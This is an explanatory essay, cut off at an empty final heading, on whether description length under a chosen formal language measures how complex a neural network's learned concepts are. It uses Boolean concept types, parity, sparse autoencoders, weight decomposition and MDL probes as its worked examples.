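# Can description length measure how complex a model's learned concepts are?

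## What a description length is and why the language matters

The description length of a concept is the size of the shortest expression for it in a stated formal language. Psychologists have used it to explain why people find some concepts harder to learn than others. Researchers who study neural networks now use versions of it to describe how complex a network's learned concepts are. However, the size depends on the language used.

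"Red or square" and "red or square but not both" are two concepts for sorting coloured shapes. The second needs a longer formula than the first if the language has only the operators "and", "or" and "not". The two formulas are equally long if the language also has exclusive-or, an operator that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

| Concept | Using "and", "or", "not" | With exclusive-or added |
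|---|---|---|
| red or square | red or square (2 mentions of a property) | red or square (2) |
| red or square but not both | (red and not square) or (not red and square) (4) | red exclusive-or square (2) |

The example comes from *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016), which concludes that neither concept is more complex than the other "in any independent, objective sense". Adding the operator did not change the shapes or which of them belong. So when a researcher reports that a network has learned a complex concept, the finding may reflect something about the network, or the concept may only look complex because the researcher's language lacks an operator.

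### Concepts and features in a neural network

A concept here is a rule that sorts inputs into members and non-members, and its extension is the set of members. For example, sorting objects by whether they are red and whether they are square gives four kinds: red squares, red non-squares, non-red squares, and everything else. The extension of "red or square" contains the first three kinds, while the extension of "red or square but not both" contains only the second and third.

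A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units, each of which outputs a number called its activation. Training adjusts the weights, which determine how strongly each unit responds to the units before it. If a trained network outputs "yes" for exactly the members of a concept, it has learned that concept as far as its behaviour goes, however it computes the answer.

A feature is something the network represents internally, though people use the word loosely. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) says it can mean a single neuron, a direction found by a sparse autoencoder, or part of a circuit, and reports that the sparse-autoencoder sense now dominates. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the Golden Gate Bridge, which a language model represents as a direction in its activation space. The model's activations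 move along that direction when the bridge comes up in the text.

Researchers look for directions because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The directions then have to overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate them. Its encoder turns a list of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder has one direction for each number, multiplies each direction by its number, and adds up the results. The SAE is trained to reproduce the original activations closely while using few non-zero numbers.

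A person or another language model then reads the texts on which a direction is most active and describes what they have in common. The description can fit the texts very well and still mislead because, as Shi and colleagues warn, the network may not use a feature that people can describe well in words.

### Grammars and literals

A description language has a grammar, which specifies its symbols and how they combine. In the grammar for the coloured shapes, a formula is a property, "not" in front of a formula, or two formulas joined by "and" or "or". The language's built-in symbols ("red", "square", the three operators) are its primitives. A literal is one mention of a property or of its negation, so "not red" is one literal and "red and not square" has two. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, measures a concept's complexity by the number of literals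 in the shortest formula that expresses it. By this measure, "red or square" scores 2 and "red or square but not both" scores 4. Other researchers count operators, or convert the whole expression to bits.

Grammars for real language models look different but raise the same problem. Boggust and colleagues built one by hand after surveying thousands of features. Its "symbol" primitive matches an exact string, "lexeme" matches the forms of a word ("color", "coloring"), and "field" matches anything in a category, such as the names of colours. The grammar can also put these in sequence, offer alternatives and restrict them to a context. They had a language model write descriptions in this grammar for 1,000 features from each layer of GPT-2-Small and Gemma-2-2B, two small language models. The average number of components rose from the early layers to the late ones, which they interpreted as growing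 complexity.

"Any colour word" counts as one component only because the grammar has fields. In a grammar with only symbols, the same feature would need a list of every colour word, and the features that now look compact would have some of the longest descriptions. Boggust and colleagues also acknowledge that many valid expressions can describe one feature, so the count may not be the smallest their grammar allows.

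### Counting the errors as well

A short description is no use if it is wrong, so researchers usually score the description and its mistakes together. The minimum description length (MDL) principle chooses, from a set of hypotheses, the one with the smallest total. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives the standard two-part form:

L(H) − log₂ P(D | H)

Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis H, and the other term is the number of bits needed to write down the data D for someone who already has H. The more probable H makes the data, the fewer bits the data take.

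The coloured shapes show how the two parts trade off. Suppose the true concept is "red or square but not both", and its formula is 10 bits longer than the one for "red or square". Suppose also that correcting each wrong label takes 2 bits (both numbers are invented). The shorter formula mislabels only red squares, so it has the lower total if the data contain fewer than five of them, and the longer formula has the lower total if there are more than five. If the language also had exclusive-or, and the two formulas were the same length, a single red square would give the true concept the lower total. So the choice of language changes which hypothesis a learner should prefer on the same evidence, at least when there is little evidence.

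Kolmogorov complexity uses a full programming language instead of the small logical one. An object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A short program can print a million alternating zeros and ones, but for most sequences of a million coin tosses, no program is much shorter than the sequence itself. No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so people use an upper bound, typically the object's compressed size. The measure is attractive mainly because of the invariance theorem. Switching from one universal language (a programming language that can run an interpreter for any other) to another changes an object's complexity by at most a constant, and that constant is the same for every object.

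### What interpretability researchers want the number for

Description length can help us choose between explanations of the same activations. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) treats a sparse autoencoder as a two-part message: the few non-zero numbers for each input, and the decoder that turns them back into activations. For one layer of GPT-2, a typical autoencoder has 25,000 directions, with about 65 active on each token (a word or piece of a word). Each active direction takes about 15 bits to identify and 7 bits for its strength, for a total of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw activations at 7 bits each would take 5,376 bits. This comparison favors the autoencoder, because it ignores the 7% of the variance that the autoencoder loses and leaves out the bits needed to send the decoder. The decoder is sent only once, so its size matters less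 as the data grow.

Their test on handwritten digits is more persuasive visually. Among autoencoders with the same reconstruction error, the one with the shortest message had features that looked like pen strokes. Sparser ones had features close to whole memorised digits, and denser ones had small fragments. Minimising the number of active features would have favoured the memorised digits.

A short message describing a network's activations may not be a short account of what the network computes. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split a network's weights into simple pieces and look for the smallest set of pieces that matters on each input. They call the size of this set a proxy for the length of the computation, and say that finding a principled, general measure of computational simplicity is still an open problem.

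Researchers also want to tell a rule from a lookup table. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates the difference with the standard example of addition on a clock face. On a clock with p hours, the full table of sums has p² entries, while the rule is one operation shared by all of them. With 97 hours, the table has 9,409 entries at 6.6 bits each, or around 62,000 bits, while the rule fits in a line of code. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) uses this contrast as a test. A hypothesis compresses the data only if its own length plus the length of the data given the hypothesis is less than the length of the data listed outright. Freeborn treats compression as necessary but not sufficient for understanding, since a network that classifies objects by their background texture has also compressed its training data.

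Whether a concept counts as a rule or a lookup table can depend on the language. Feldman points out that anyone can write a concept as a verbatim list of its members, with one literal per property for each member. For "red or square", the list has three entries and six literals, and it can be shortened to two literals. For "red or square but not both", the list has two entries and four literals, and it is already the shortest formula that uses only "and", "or" and "not". If the language also has exclusive-or, the formula shortens to two literals and the concept counts as a rule.

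The last use of description length is to predict which of two concepts a network will learn when both fit the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, trained networks on images of digits in which three cues could reveal the label: the digit's shape, its colour, and a small watermark. They estimated a description length for a predictor that used each cue alone, then calculated the amount of data at which the lowest total description length should switch from one cue to another. The predicted and observed switch points had a correlation of 0.976.

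That is an impressive fit, but the lengths came from training runs rather than a grammar. A cue gets a longer code if a network needs more examples to learn it. The result therefore supports description length in the learner's own terms, but leaves open whether a formula written by a person would fit as well. *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning* (2024) offers some evidence that it might. It found that large language models learn a new numerical concept from examples in the prompt better when the concept has a shorter formula.

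A measure can also rise with description length for unrelated reasons. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes an experiment with small language models and a false multiplication rule that contained between 1 and 64 arbitrary constants. If the models' preference for correct answers depended on description length, it should have grown as the false rule got longer. One measure of the preference did grow, but only because models that had not learned the constants spread their probability over all of them, which raised the score.

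### Is the complexity in the concept or in the language?

Feldman holds that complexity is a property of the concept itself. He calls the number of literals in a concept's shortest formula "an essentially universal measure" of its intrinsic mathematical complexity and likens this measure to Kolmogorov complexity. He found that people have more trouble with concepts whose shortest formulas are longer, and he concludes that "human conceptual difficulty reflects intrinsic mathematical complexity after all".

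Piantadosi and colleagues hold that a concept's complexity is defined only relative to a language. They take the point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman (not their co-author Noah Goodman), whose puzzle about the invented colour word "grue" also depends on the freedom to choose a language's primitives.

Examples with more than two properties favour the relative view. Four yes-or-no properties distinguish 16 kinds of object and so allow 65,536 different concepts. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, compare the shortest formulas for all of these concepts in three languages. With nine operators, no concept needs more than 8 symbols. The maximum rises to 16 with only "not both" and to 35 with only "or" and "not". No language can make every description short, because at most 2ᵏ hypotheses can have descriptions of k bits or fewer (*Recursive Language Models Generalize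 Out of Domain*, 2026). The choice of language determines which concepts have short descriptions.

The invariance theorem still supports Feldman's side, and Piantadosi and colleagues concede in a footnote that Kolmogorov complexity comes close to resolving the problem. How close depends on the size of the constant that bounds how much description lengths can differ between languages. The two concepts about red squares differ by two literals, so if the constant is larger than that, another language could reverse their order.

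### Three things "really complex" could mean

Some of this disagreement is about what the word means. People use it for at least three claims, and later sections test each one.

The most ambitious claim is that the concept has a long description in every reasonable language. This depends on which languages count as reasonable, because anyone can shorten a concept's description by adding a primitive that names it. The claim already fails for "red or square but not both" if exclusive-or is a reasonable primitive, and it seems to be one, since most programming languages supply it. The claim might hold for larger concepts.

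A more modest claim is that the concept is long in the language the learner uses. Complexity then depends on the learner. In people, psychologists call this hypothesised language the language of thought. Piantadosi and colleagues investigate it using the fact that description length depends on the language. If people find "red or square but not both" harder than "red or square", that is evidence that exclusive-or is not one of their primitives. A network's primitives would be whatever its architecture and earlier training have made easy to use. Marty and colleagues similarly note in a footnote that a learning algorithm can have prior knowledge of the task built into its primitives, which changes the description length. A network that already computes exclusive-or for some other purpose might learn "red or square but not both" from a handful of examples.

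The least demanding claim is that description length predicts how fast a learner picks up a concept, which errors it makes, or what happens to a network's output when a researcher intervenes on its activations. This claim doesn't require anything inside the learner to correspond to the formula. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik propose measuring ease of learning directly, by training networks, and treating formula length as a rough approximation to it. They study quantifiers, and find that networks learn "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2". "At least 4" is monotone: if at least 4 people like hiking, and everyone who likes hiking likes the outdoors, then at least 4 people like the outdoors. When they used both measures to predict how monotone a quantifier is, ease of learning had a much stronger effect, and formula length added very little to it. The order of difficulty was also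 largely the same in two quite different kinds of network. They accept that the order cannot be the same for every learner and every set of concepts, but conjecture that it is for the concepts human languages use. If they are right, a description length is worth computing as a predictor only where it gives something that a training run does not, such as a forecast before any training or an explanation of why one concept is harder than another.

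## Deciding what to describe: a function, activations or weights

Before anyone can find the shortest description of a feature, they have to decide what they are describing. Suppose a language model has a direction that becomes active on colour words. A researcher who calls this feature complex could mean any of these:

- The rule for which texts activate it is long. This concerns the function from inputs to the feature's value, and a formula or a program describes it.
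- Its activations take many bits to record. This concerns how often the feature is active and how finely its strength varies.
- The network needs a lot of machinery to compute it. This concerns the weights.
- It is hard to read out. This concerns how much work a decoder has to do to recover the feature's value from the input or from an earlier layer.

Researchers have published measures of all four, often under the same name, and the measures can put the same features in different orders.

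### The function

A formula for a feature depends only on which inputs activate the feature. Two networks that respond to the same texts get the same formula, even if one has memorised a list and the other applies a rule. So a formula is the right thing to measure if we want to know which concept a network has learned, but not if we want to know how the network computes it.

The length of the formula can depend on two choices besides the grammar. The first is a threshold, which is needed because a feature's activation is a number, while a concept has only members and non-members. With a low threshold, the colour feature might also include "bright" and "paint", and the formula would need extra clauses for them. The second is the set of inputs on which the formula must be right. A formula that only has to work on English prose can be shorter than one that also has to work on web pages, where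 colours appear as numerical codes.

### The activations

Ayonrinde and colleagues count the bits in their two-part message, made up of the active features and the decoder. Leaving the decoder aside, the cost per input is at most roughly

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

where L₀ is the number of active features, D is the number of directions in the dictionary, and B is the number of bits for each feature's strength. This is the sum behind the 1,405 bits per token for GPT-2.

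An autoencoder never reproduces the activations exactly, and if errors were ignored, the shortest message would be an empty one. The minimum description length is therefore defined as the length of the shortest message from any autoencoder whose loss is below a chosen tolerance ε, so it depends on ε. The loss can be either the reconstruction error or how much worse the language model's predictions become when the reconstructed activations replace the real ones.

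They also require "independent additivity": the explanation of several active features should be the sum of the explanations of each one. Without this, a person would have to study combinations of features, and a dictionary of 25,000 features has over 300 million pairs alone. An ordinary SAE decoder meets the requirement because it adds up directions. A more powerful decoder might allow a shorter message, but nobody could then say what one feature contributes without knowing the others. The requirement also gives each feature its own description length, since the length of the message becomes a sum over features. If we know how often a feature takes each value, its average description length is the entropy of those values, which is one bit per input for a feature that is on half the time at a fixed strength.

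Sparsity lowers L₀, but reaching the same error with fewer active features usually takes a larger dictionary, which raises log₂ D. In the extreme case, the dictionary has one entry per data point and each input activates a single feature, which is as sparse as a useful code can be. However, the sender still has to identify that entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257. Identifying one entry takes 128 × log₂ 50,257, or about 1,999 bits. They report a total of 13,993 bits per token, which is 1,999 multiplied by the 7 bits for the feature's strength. Their own formula adds the 7 instead, giving 2,006. Both totals exceed the ordinary autoencoder's 1,405 bits.

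A real dataset contains far fewer sequences than that, so a memorised dictionary can seem to give a very short description. With a billion data points, identifying one takes only 30 bits. But the decoder must hold a billion entries, each as long as the 5,376 bits of raw activations it stands for, so the full message is longer than the raw data. Leaving out the decoder is reasonable for a dictionary of fixed size, but not for one that grows with the data.

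Their autoencoders for handwritten digits show the same trade-off on a small scale. Those they compared all had a mean squared error of about 0.0150. They rounded the activations as coarsely as they could without hurting the reconstruction, to about 5 bits per non-zero activation, which changed the error by only 0.0001. In narrow autoencoders with many active features, the activation strengths took up most of the description, so its length rose in proportion to the number of active features (L₀). In very wide ones, most of the bits specified which features were active. The autoencoder with the pen-stroke features was between these extremes. Those strokes are sensible parts of the images, but there was no trained classifier whose own features they could be compared with.

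The measure also gives a rule for when a combination of features should get its own entry. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of inputs, independently of each other (the numbers here are invented). An autoencoder can keep one entry for A and one for B, or split them into three: A alone, B alone, and both together. The split version always has fewer active features, here 0.19 per input on average instead of 0.20. But it takes 0.95 bits per input instead of 0.94, so the shorter description uses one entry for each feature. If A and B are still each active on 10% of inputs but occur together on 8%, the split version takes only 0.69 bits, so the combination gets its own entry even though its formula, "A and B", hasn't changed.

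A short code for a feature's activations mostly shows that the feature is rare or predictable. A feature that is on for half of all inputs takes one bit per input to encode, whether it detects commas or sarcasm.

### The weights

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) describe a network's weights instead of its activations. They treat all the weights as one long vector and split it into components that add up to the original. For example, if a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, the weights that store it should form one component, even if they are scattered over several layers. Deleting that component should leave the output unchanged on inputs where the network does not use the fact.

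Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains the components to meet three conditions. They have to sum to the network's weights. On each input, the few components that matter most have to reproduce the network's output without the rest. And each component has to be simple, which they define by the rank of its matrices. A rank-one matrix responds to one direction in the activations it receives and writes one direction in the activations it produces, and a matrix of rank r needs r such pairs. The cost of an input x is then

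Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

where P_c,l is the part of component c in layer l, and s_c(x) is 1 if the component is active on x and 0 if not. In training they use a smooth substitute for the rank. The formula is a description length of sorts, counted in read-and-write pairs instead of literals.

They tested the method on three toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew, including one with more features than dimensions and one that computes more functions than it has neurons. It recovered those mechanisms with a small error. It scales poorly because each component is as large as the whole network, and the researcher has to guess in advance how many components an input needs. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced the full-sized components with rank-one pieces. They also trained a small function for each piece to predict how far they could shrink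 it on a given input without changing the output, and checked the predictions by shrinking the pieces by random amounts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a variant that reconstructs the gradients of individual examples instead of the weights.

Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) describe a degenerate solution for decompositions of weights, much like the dictionary with one entry per data point. It has a separate component for every training example, tuned to give the network's exact output on that example and treated as unimportant on all others. One leftover component makes the components add up to the network's weights. Each training input then needs only one component, and the description fits the training data perfectly, but it is a lookup table that someone could build without looking inside the network.

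They rule this out by requiring the output to stay nearly the same when unimportant components are removed, fully or partially, in any combination. A component for one example will usually spoil the output if it stays on while the network processes another. Since nobody can check every combination, they search for the most damaging ones. This method decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into components that people could mostly interpret. The guarantee is still weak, because combinations of supposedly unimportant components can change the output drastically. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the output distribution has changed, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the approach "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, which seems optimistic given that result, although they also argue that a useful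 decomposition need not preserve the output under every possible removal.

We can also measure how precisely the weights must be written down, instead of counting pieces. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) does this with singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weights give the same behaviour. Around a trained network, there is a region of weights whose loss is within ε of the network's own. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. If λ is small, the region stays large, so a rough description of the weights is enough.

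For example, if a model has two weights and both matter, λ is 1, and writing them down to a tolerance of 1/1024 takes about λ log₂ 1024 = 10 bits. If one of them has no effect, λ is ½ and 5 bits are enough. With d weights that all matter independently, λ is d/2. λ is usually lower in neural networks, so they can be compressed much more than the number of weights suggests.

Urdshals and colleagues prove that some two-part code has an excess length of

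λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term

where n is the number of data points and m is a second constant of the same geometry. The excess is over the code of someone who already knows the true distribution. Their code gives shorter names to hypotheses that fill more of the space of possible weights. So the architecture takes the place of the grammar: a hypothesis is simple if many settings of this particular network produce it.

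To test the link with compression, they took Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. Models with a higher estimated λ needed less rounding to reach that increase. The relationship was linear over a large part of training, with an R² of 0.98, but this fit leaves out some checkpoints. The estimates of λ are also sensitive to the settings used to compute them and probably differ noticeably from the true values.

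This gives one number for a whole model, but we want one for a single concept. Braun and colleagues mention a version of the learning coefficient that covers only a subset of the data, which could be the inputs where a concept matters. However, someone would have to choose that subset first, whereas parameter decomposition is meant to find it.

### How hard the feature is to read out

To test whether a network represents some property, such as a word's part of speech, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the property from the network's activations. A large enough probe can learn the property by itself, whatever the activations contain, so high accuracy alone doesn't show that the network represents it.

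Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, dealt with this by replacing accuracy with a code length. In their setup, a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. They agree in advance on the probe's architecture, its random starting point and how to train it. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without any model, and both sides train the same probe on them. The sender then uses the probe's predictions to encode the next block, and both sides retrain on all the labels sent so far. They repeat this until the receiver has every label, so the sender never has to transmit the probe's weights. The total code is short if the probe learns to predict well from few examples. Voita and Titov also tried a code that explicitly includes the weights, and it led to the same conclusions.

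Their test used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a control task in which each word has a random part of speech that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn the control only by memorising words. On ELMo's lowest layer, the probe was more accurate on the random labels (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), but the random labels needed a longer code, 267 kilobits against 163. One layer up, the gap widened to 470 kilobits for the random labels against 85 for the real ones. Researchers still use this kind of probe, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

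Code lengths also stayed more stable than accuracy when Voita and Titov changed the probe's size. But all ten of their probes were small neural networks with one or two hidden layers. The sender and receiver have to agree on a kind of probe beforehand, just as two people exchanging formulas have to agree on a grammar.

V-information makes this choice explicit. Ordinary mutual information says how much one variable reveals about another to an observer with unlimited computing power. Encrypting an image leaves it unchanged, since the encrypted image still determines the original. In practice, though, an encrypted image is useless to anyone without the key. V-information counts only what a decoder from a chosen family V can extract:

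I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

Here H_V(z) is the average number of bits needed to encode z using the best predictor in V that does not see x, and H_V(z | x) is that average for the best predictor in V that sees x.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, used it to score 10,000 features of ResNet50, an image classifier they trained on ImageNet photographs. The features are directions in the second-to-last layer. For each feature, they measured how much of it a linear probe could extract from each earlier layer, averaged these amounts, and subtracted the average from 1. A feature that a linear probe can read from the first layer onward scores near 0, and one that becomes readable only in the last layers scores near 1.

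The simplest features responded to sky, sea, lines and watermarks. The most complex responded to whiskers and insect legs, and those for ears and curves were nearly as complex. This ranking matches what most people would guess, which is somewhat reassuring, but Fel and colleagues looked at only 30 clusters of features and call this part exploratory.

More complex features tended to arise later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between the complexity score and how late a linear probe could read the feature from the second-to-last layer. After the first pass through the data, the features that most influenced the network's decisions were no simpler than the others, but by the end of training they were simpler. This was partly because the top 1% of features by importance became simpler during training, so that a probe could read them from progressively earlier layers.

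ResNet50 has shortcut connections that copy a layer's activations forward unchanged, alongside a main path that transforms them. After the third block of layers, the shortcuts already carried nearly all the information about the 100 simplest features. The 100 most complex features built up gradually along both paths. This result is less surprising than the one about training, because the score already defines a complex feature as one that cannot be read from early layers.

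The score assumes that each layer makes every feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If a network stores a feature in a form that a linear probe cannot read until a later layer, the score overstates the feature's complexity. Fel and colleagues accept that the assumption clearly fails early in training, so some of the simplification they saw in important features may be a change in how the network stores them.

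A larger family of decoders V would avoid this problem, but if V contains every possible function, V-information becomes ordinary mutual information, and the encrypted image is as readable as the original. If V is very weak, nothing is readable. The measure is informative only for families in between, so a researcher has to pick one, and the result depends on that choice just as description length under a grammar depends on the choice of primitives.

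### One concept under all four measures

Parity shows how much these measures can differ. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) trains networks on 40-bit inputs whose label is the parity of three fixed bits, which the network has to discover. The table compares this concept with two others on the same inputs, assuming the bits are independent and each is true half the time.

| Measure | One chosen bit is true | At least one of three is true | An odd number of three are true |
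|---|---|---|---|
| Literals, using "and", "or", "not" | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Literals, with exclusive-or added | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bits per input to record the answer | 1 | 0.54 | 1 |
| Total rank of the weights in a small network | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| What a linear probe can read from the inputs | everything | everything | nothing |

Parity is by far the most complex of the three by formula length if the language lacks exclusive-or, but adding exclusive-or to the language makes parity tie with "at least one".

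When the activations are described, parity takes exactly as many bits to encode as a single input bit, because both are true half the time. "At least one" has a shorter description because it is true for seven inputs in eight, so a receiver can usually guess it. The description length also depends on the decoder. If the message already contains the three input bits, it must still include parity as a fourth feature for a linear decoder, but a decoder that can compute exclusive-or can work out parity from the three bits.

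For the weights, both concepts can be computed by networks with one hidden layer, whose units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If r is that operation and t is the number of true bits among the three, parity is r(t) − 2r(t − 1) + 2r(t − 2), which equals 0, 1, 0, 1 as t goes from 0 to 3, and "at least one" is r(t) − r(t − 1). Every hidden unit in both networks reads t, so the first weight matrix has rank one. The second also has rank one because there is only one output. The networks differ in their number of hidden units and their thresholds, neither of which adds to the rank. A trained network may well be messier, but this hand-built example illustrates Bushnaq and colleagues' warning that rank can fail to measure computational complexity. The learning coefficient might separate the two concepts, since parity also needs the right weights for a third hidden unit.

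A linear probe can't get parity from the raw bits because parity is true half the time whatever value any one bit has, so the probe's best estimate is always one half. But parity is simpler than "at least one" for decoders that write a true-or-false function as a sum of products. *Inductive Biases and Variable Creation in Self-Attention Mechanisms* (2021) notes that parities are the basic building blocks of such sums. If true is −1 and false is 1, the parity of three bits is their product, while "at least one" is a sum of eight terms.

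A code like Voita and Titov's depends just as heavily on the learner. There are 9,880 ways to choose three bits out of 40, so naming the right three takes about 13 bits. A learner that uses Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, can find them without using the fact that only three bits matter. As *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) points out, it needs a number of examples proportional to the number of inputs, which here means a little over 40 labels at one bit each. With a linear probe, every label takes a full bit, however many the sender has already transmitted. Neural networks fall in between. *Wavelet-Based Parity Detection Revisited* (2025) cites a proof that two-layer networks can learn such parities under certain input distributions where fixed linear representations are inefficient, but the learning can be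 slow. In the 2021 experiments, transformers (the architecture behind current language models) trained for 10,000 steps of 2,048 examples each and did not learn any parity with more than 50 inputs.

All of these lengths are for reading parity from the raw bits. Once a network has computed parity and stored it along a direction, a linear probe needs only a few labels to find it. On the scale that Fel and colleagues use, parity would score 0.7 in a ten-layer network that makes it fully readable in the eighth layer and keeps it readable afterwards. It would score 0.1 if the network did so in the second layer instead.

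## Writing the grammar and finding the shortest description

To get a concept's description length, a researcher has to write a grammar and then find the shortest formula in it that expresses the concept. Either step can change which of two concepts comes out as more complex. Six concepts that psychologists have used since 1961 show this well because they are small enough to work out by hand.

Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins introduced a set of concepts about objects with three yes-or-no properties. Each concept contains exactly four of the eight possible kinds of object. There are 70 such concepts, but many have the same structure. "Red" becomes "square" if we swap the names of those two properties, and "not red" if we swap "yes" and "no" for red. Treating concepts like these as the same leaves six types, as Vigo explains in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept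 learning* (2009). Below, a is "red", b is "square" and c is "large". Three digits give an object's values for a, b and c, so 101 is red, not square, and large.

| Type | Members | In words |
|---|---|---|
| I | 000, 001, 010, 011 | not red |
| II | 000, 001, 110, 111 | red and square, or neither |
| III | 000, 001, 010, 101 | small and not red, or large and not square |
| IV | 000, 001, 010, 100 | at most one of red, square and large |
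| V | 000, 001, 010, 111 | red exactly when both square and large |
| VI | 000, 011, 101, 110 | an even number of red, square and large |

### Two wrong lengths

Feldman wrote each type as a formula using only "and", "or" and "not". He started from the full list of members, which takes 12 literals for every type, and shortened it by factoring out whatever several members share. He reported lengths of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for types I to VI. These match the order in which people find the types difficult, but types III and IV have shorter formulas than the ones he found.

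His formula for type III is (not-a and not (b and c)) or (a and not-b and c). The first half covers three members by factoring out "not-a", and the second half uses three literals to describe the fourth, 101. But 101 differs from another member, 001, only in a, so "not-b and c" describes both. "Not-a and not-c" describes the remaining members, 000 and 010. The result is (not-a and not-c) or (not-b and c), which has four literals instead of six. None of the four non-members satisfies either half.

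For type IV, Feldman uses three literals to cover 100, with "a and not-b and not-c". Without the "a", the term also covers 000, which is already a member, so five literals are enough for the whole concept. The corrected literal counts for types I to VI are 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10.

In *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (2006), Vigo found shorter formulas with a procedure based partly on the Quine–McCluskey method. This method merges members that differ in one property, continues until no more merges are possible, and then picks groups that together contain every member. The shorter lengths no longer predict the human order. Feldman had tested 41 types of concept, and Vigo later reported that 9 of the 41 published lengths were too long. Feldman published a larger catalogue of 253 types in 2003, and *Complexity minimization in rule-based category learning* (2007) revised the lengths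 of 148 of them using a new minimisation procedure.

The lengths have already been corrected twice, but we can prove that the new ones are minimal for the first five types. In any formula, we can move every "not" inward until it stands directly in front of a property, without changing the number of literals. If a property then appears only without "not", giving an object that property can never turn it from a member into a non-member. If the property appears only with "not", giving it to an object can never turn a non-member into a member. In type V, making an object red turns the member 000 into the non-member 100, and the non-member 011 into the member 111. So "red" has to appear both with and without "not". The same is true of "square" and "large", so type V needs at least six literals. The same argument gives a minimum of four for type II, and also for type III, where only "large" has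 to appear both ways.

Type IV needs a different argument. If "square" and "large" each appear only once, a single operator joins the part of the formula containing "square" to the part containing "large". For objects that are not red, type IV reduces to "not square or not large", so that operator must be "or". For red objects, it reduces to "not square and not large", so the operator must be "and". The operator can't be both, so "square" and "large" can't each appear only once. The same argument applies to any other pair of properties. At least two of the three properties must therefore appear at least twice, so the formula needs at least five literals. For type VI, the argument used for type V shows only that the length is at least six. Proving that it is 10 takes a harder argument or an exhaustive search.

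### Changing the operators

In *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013) print the corrected formulas and object that there is no good reason to allow only "and", "or" and "not". So we add exclusive-or and its negation, "if and only if" ("iff"), which is true when its two inputs are both true or both false.

| Type | Using "and", "or", "not" | Literals | With exclusive-or and "iff" added | Literals |
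|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | not-a | 1 | not-a | 1 |
| II | (a and b) or (not-a and not-b) | 4 | a iff b | 2 |
| III | (not-a and not-c) or (not-b and c) | 4 | no shorter formula | 4 |
| IV | (not-a and (not-b or not-c)) or (not-b and not-c) | 5 | no shorter formula | 5 |
| V | (not-a and (not-b or not-c)) or (a and b and c) | 6 | a iff (b and c) | 3 |
| VI | (a and ((b and not-c) or (not-b and c))) or (not-a and ((b and c) or (not-b and not-c))) | 10 | a iff (b exclusive-or c) | 3 |

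Adding an operator that computes parity moves type VI from the longest concept to one of the shorter ones, and type IV, which was in the middle, becomes the longest. Type VI shortens the most because it is parity with a "not" in front.

We could add other operators that are no more contrived than exclusive-or. With the "if … then … else" construction found in most programming languages, type III becomes "if c then not-b, else not-a", which has three literals. An operator for "at most one of" brings type IV to three literals too. The lengths of the six types are then 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 3, so length only measures how many of the three properties matter.

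### Changing the properties

The choice of properties matters just as much. Suppose we replace "square" with "matching", which is true of red squares and of objects that are neither red nor square. "Matching" is constructed in the same way as "grue". "Red", "matching" and "large" still distinguish all eight kinds of object. But type II now takes one literal, "matching", while "square" becomes "red iff matching", which takes four literals if the language lacks "iff".

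In an experiment with people, the researcher can choose properties that the participants will notice. Feldman, for example, showed people drawings of amoebas that varied in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. Someone describing a feature of a language model has to decide whether the properties are characters, tokens, words or something more abstract. Boggust and colleagues made one such decision when they built their grammar by hand.

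Properties can also come from comparing a measurement with a constant. Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, use primitives such as "length is less than 2". They also suggest that each learned concept can serve as a property in later ones.

### Normal forms and named parts

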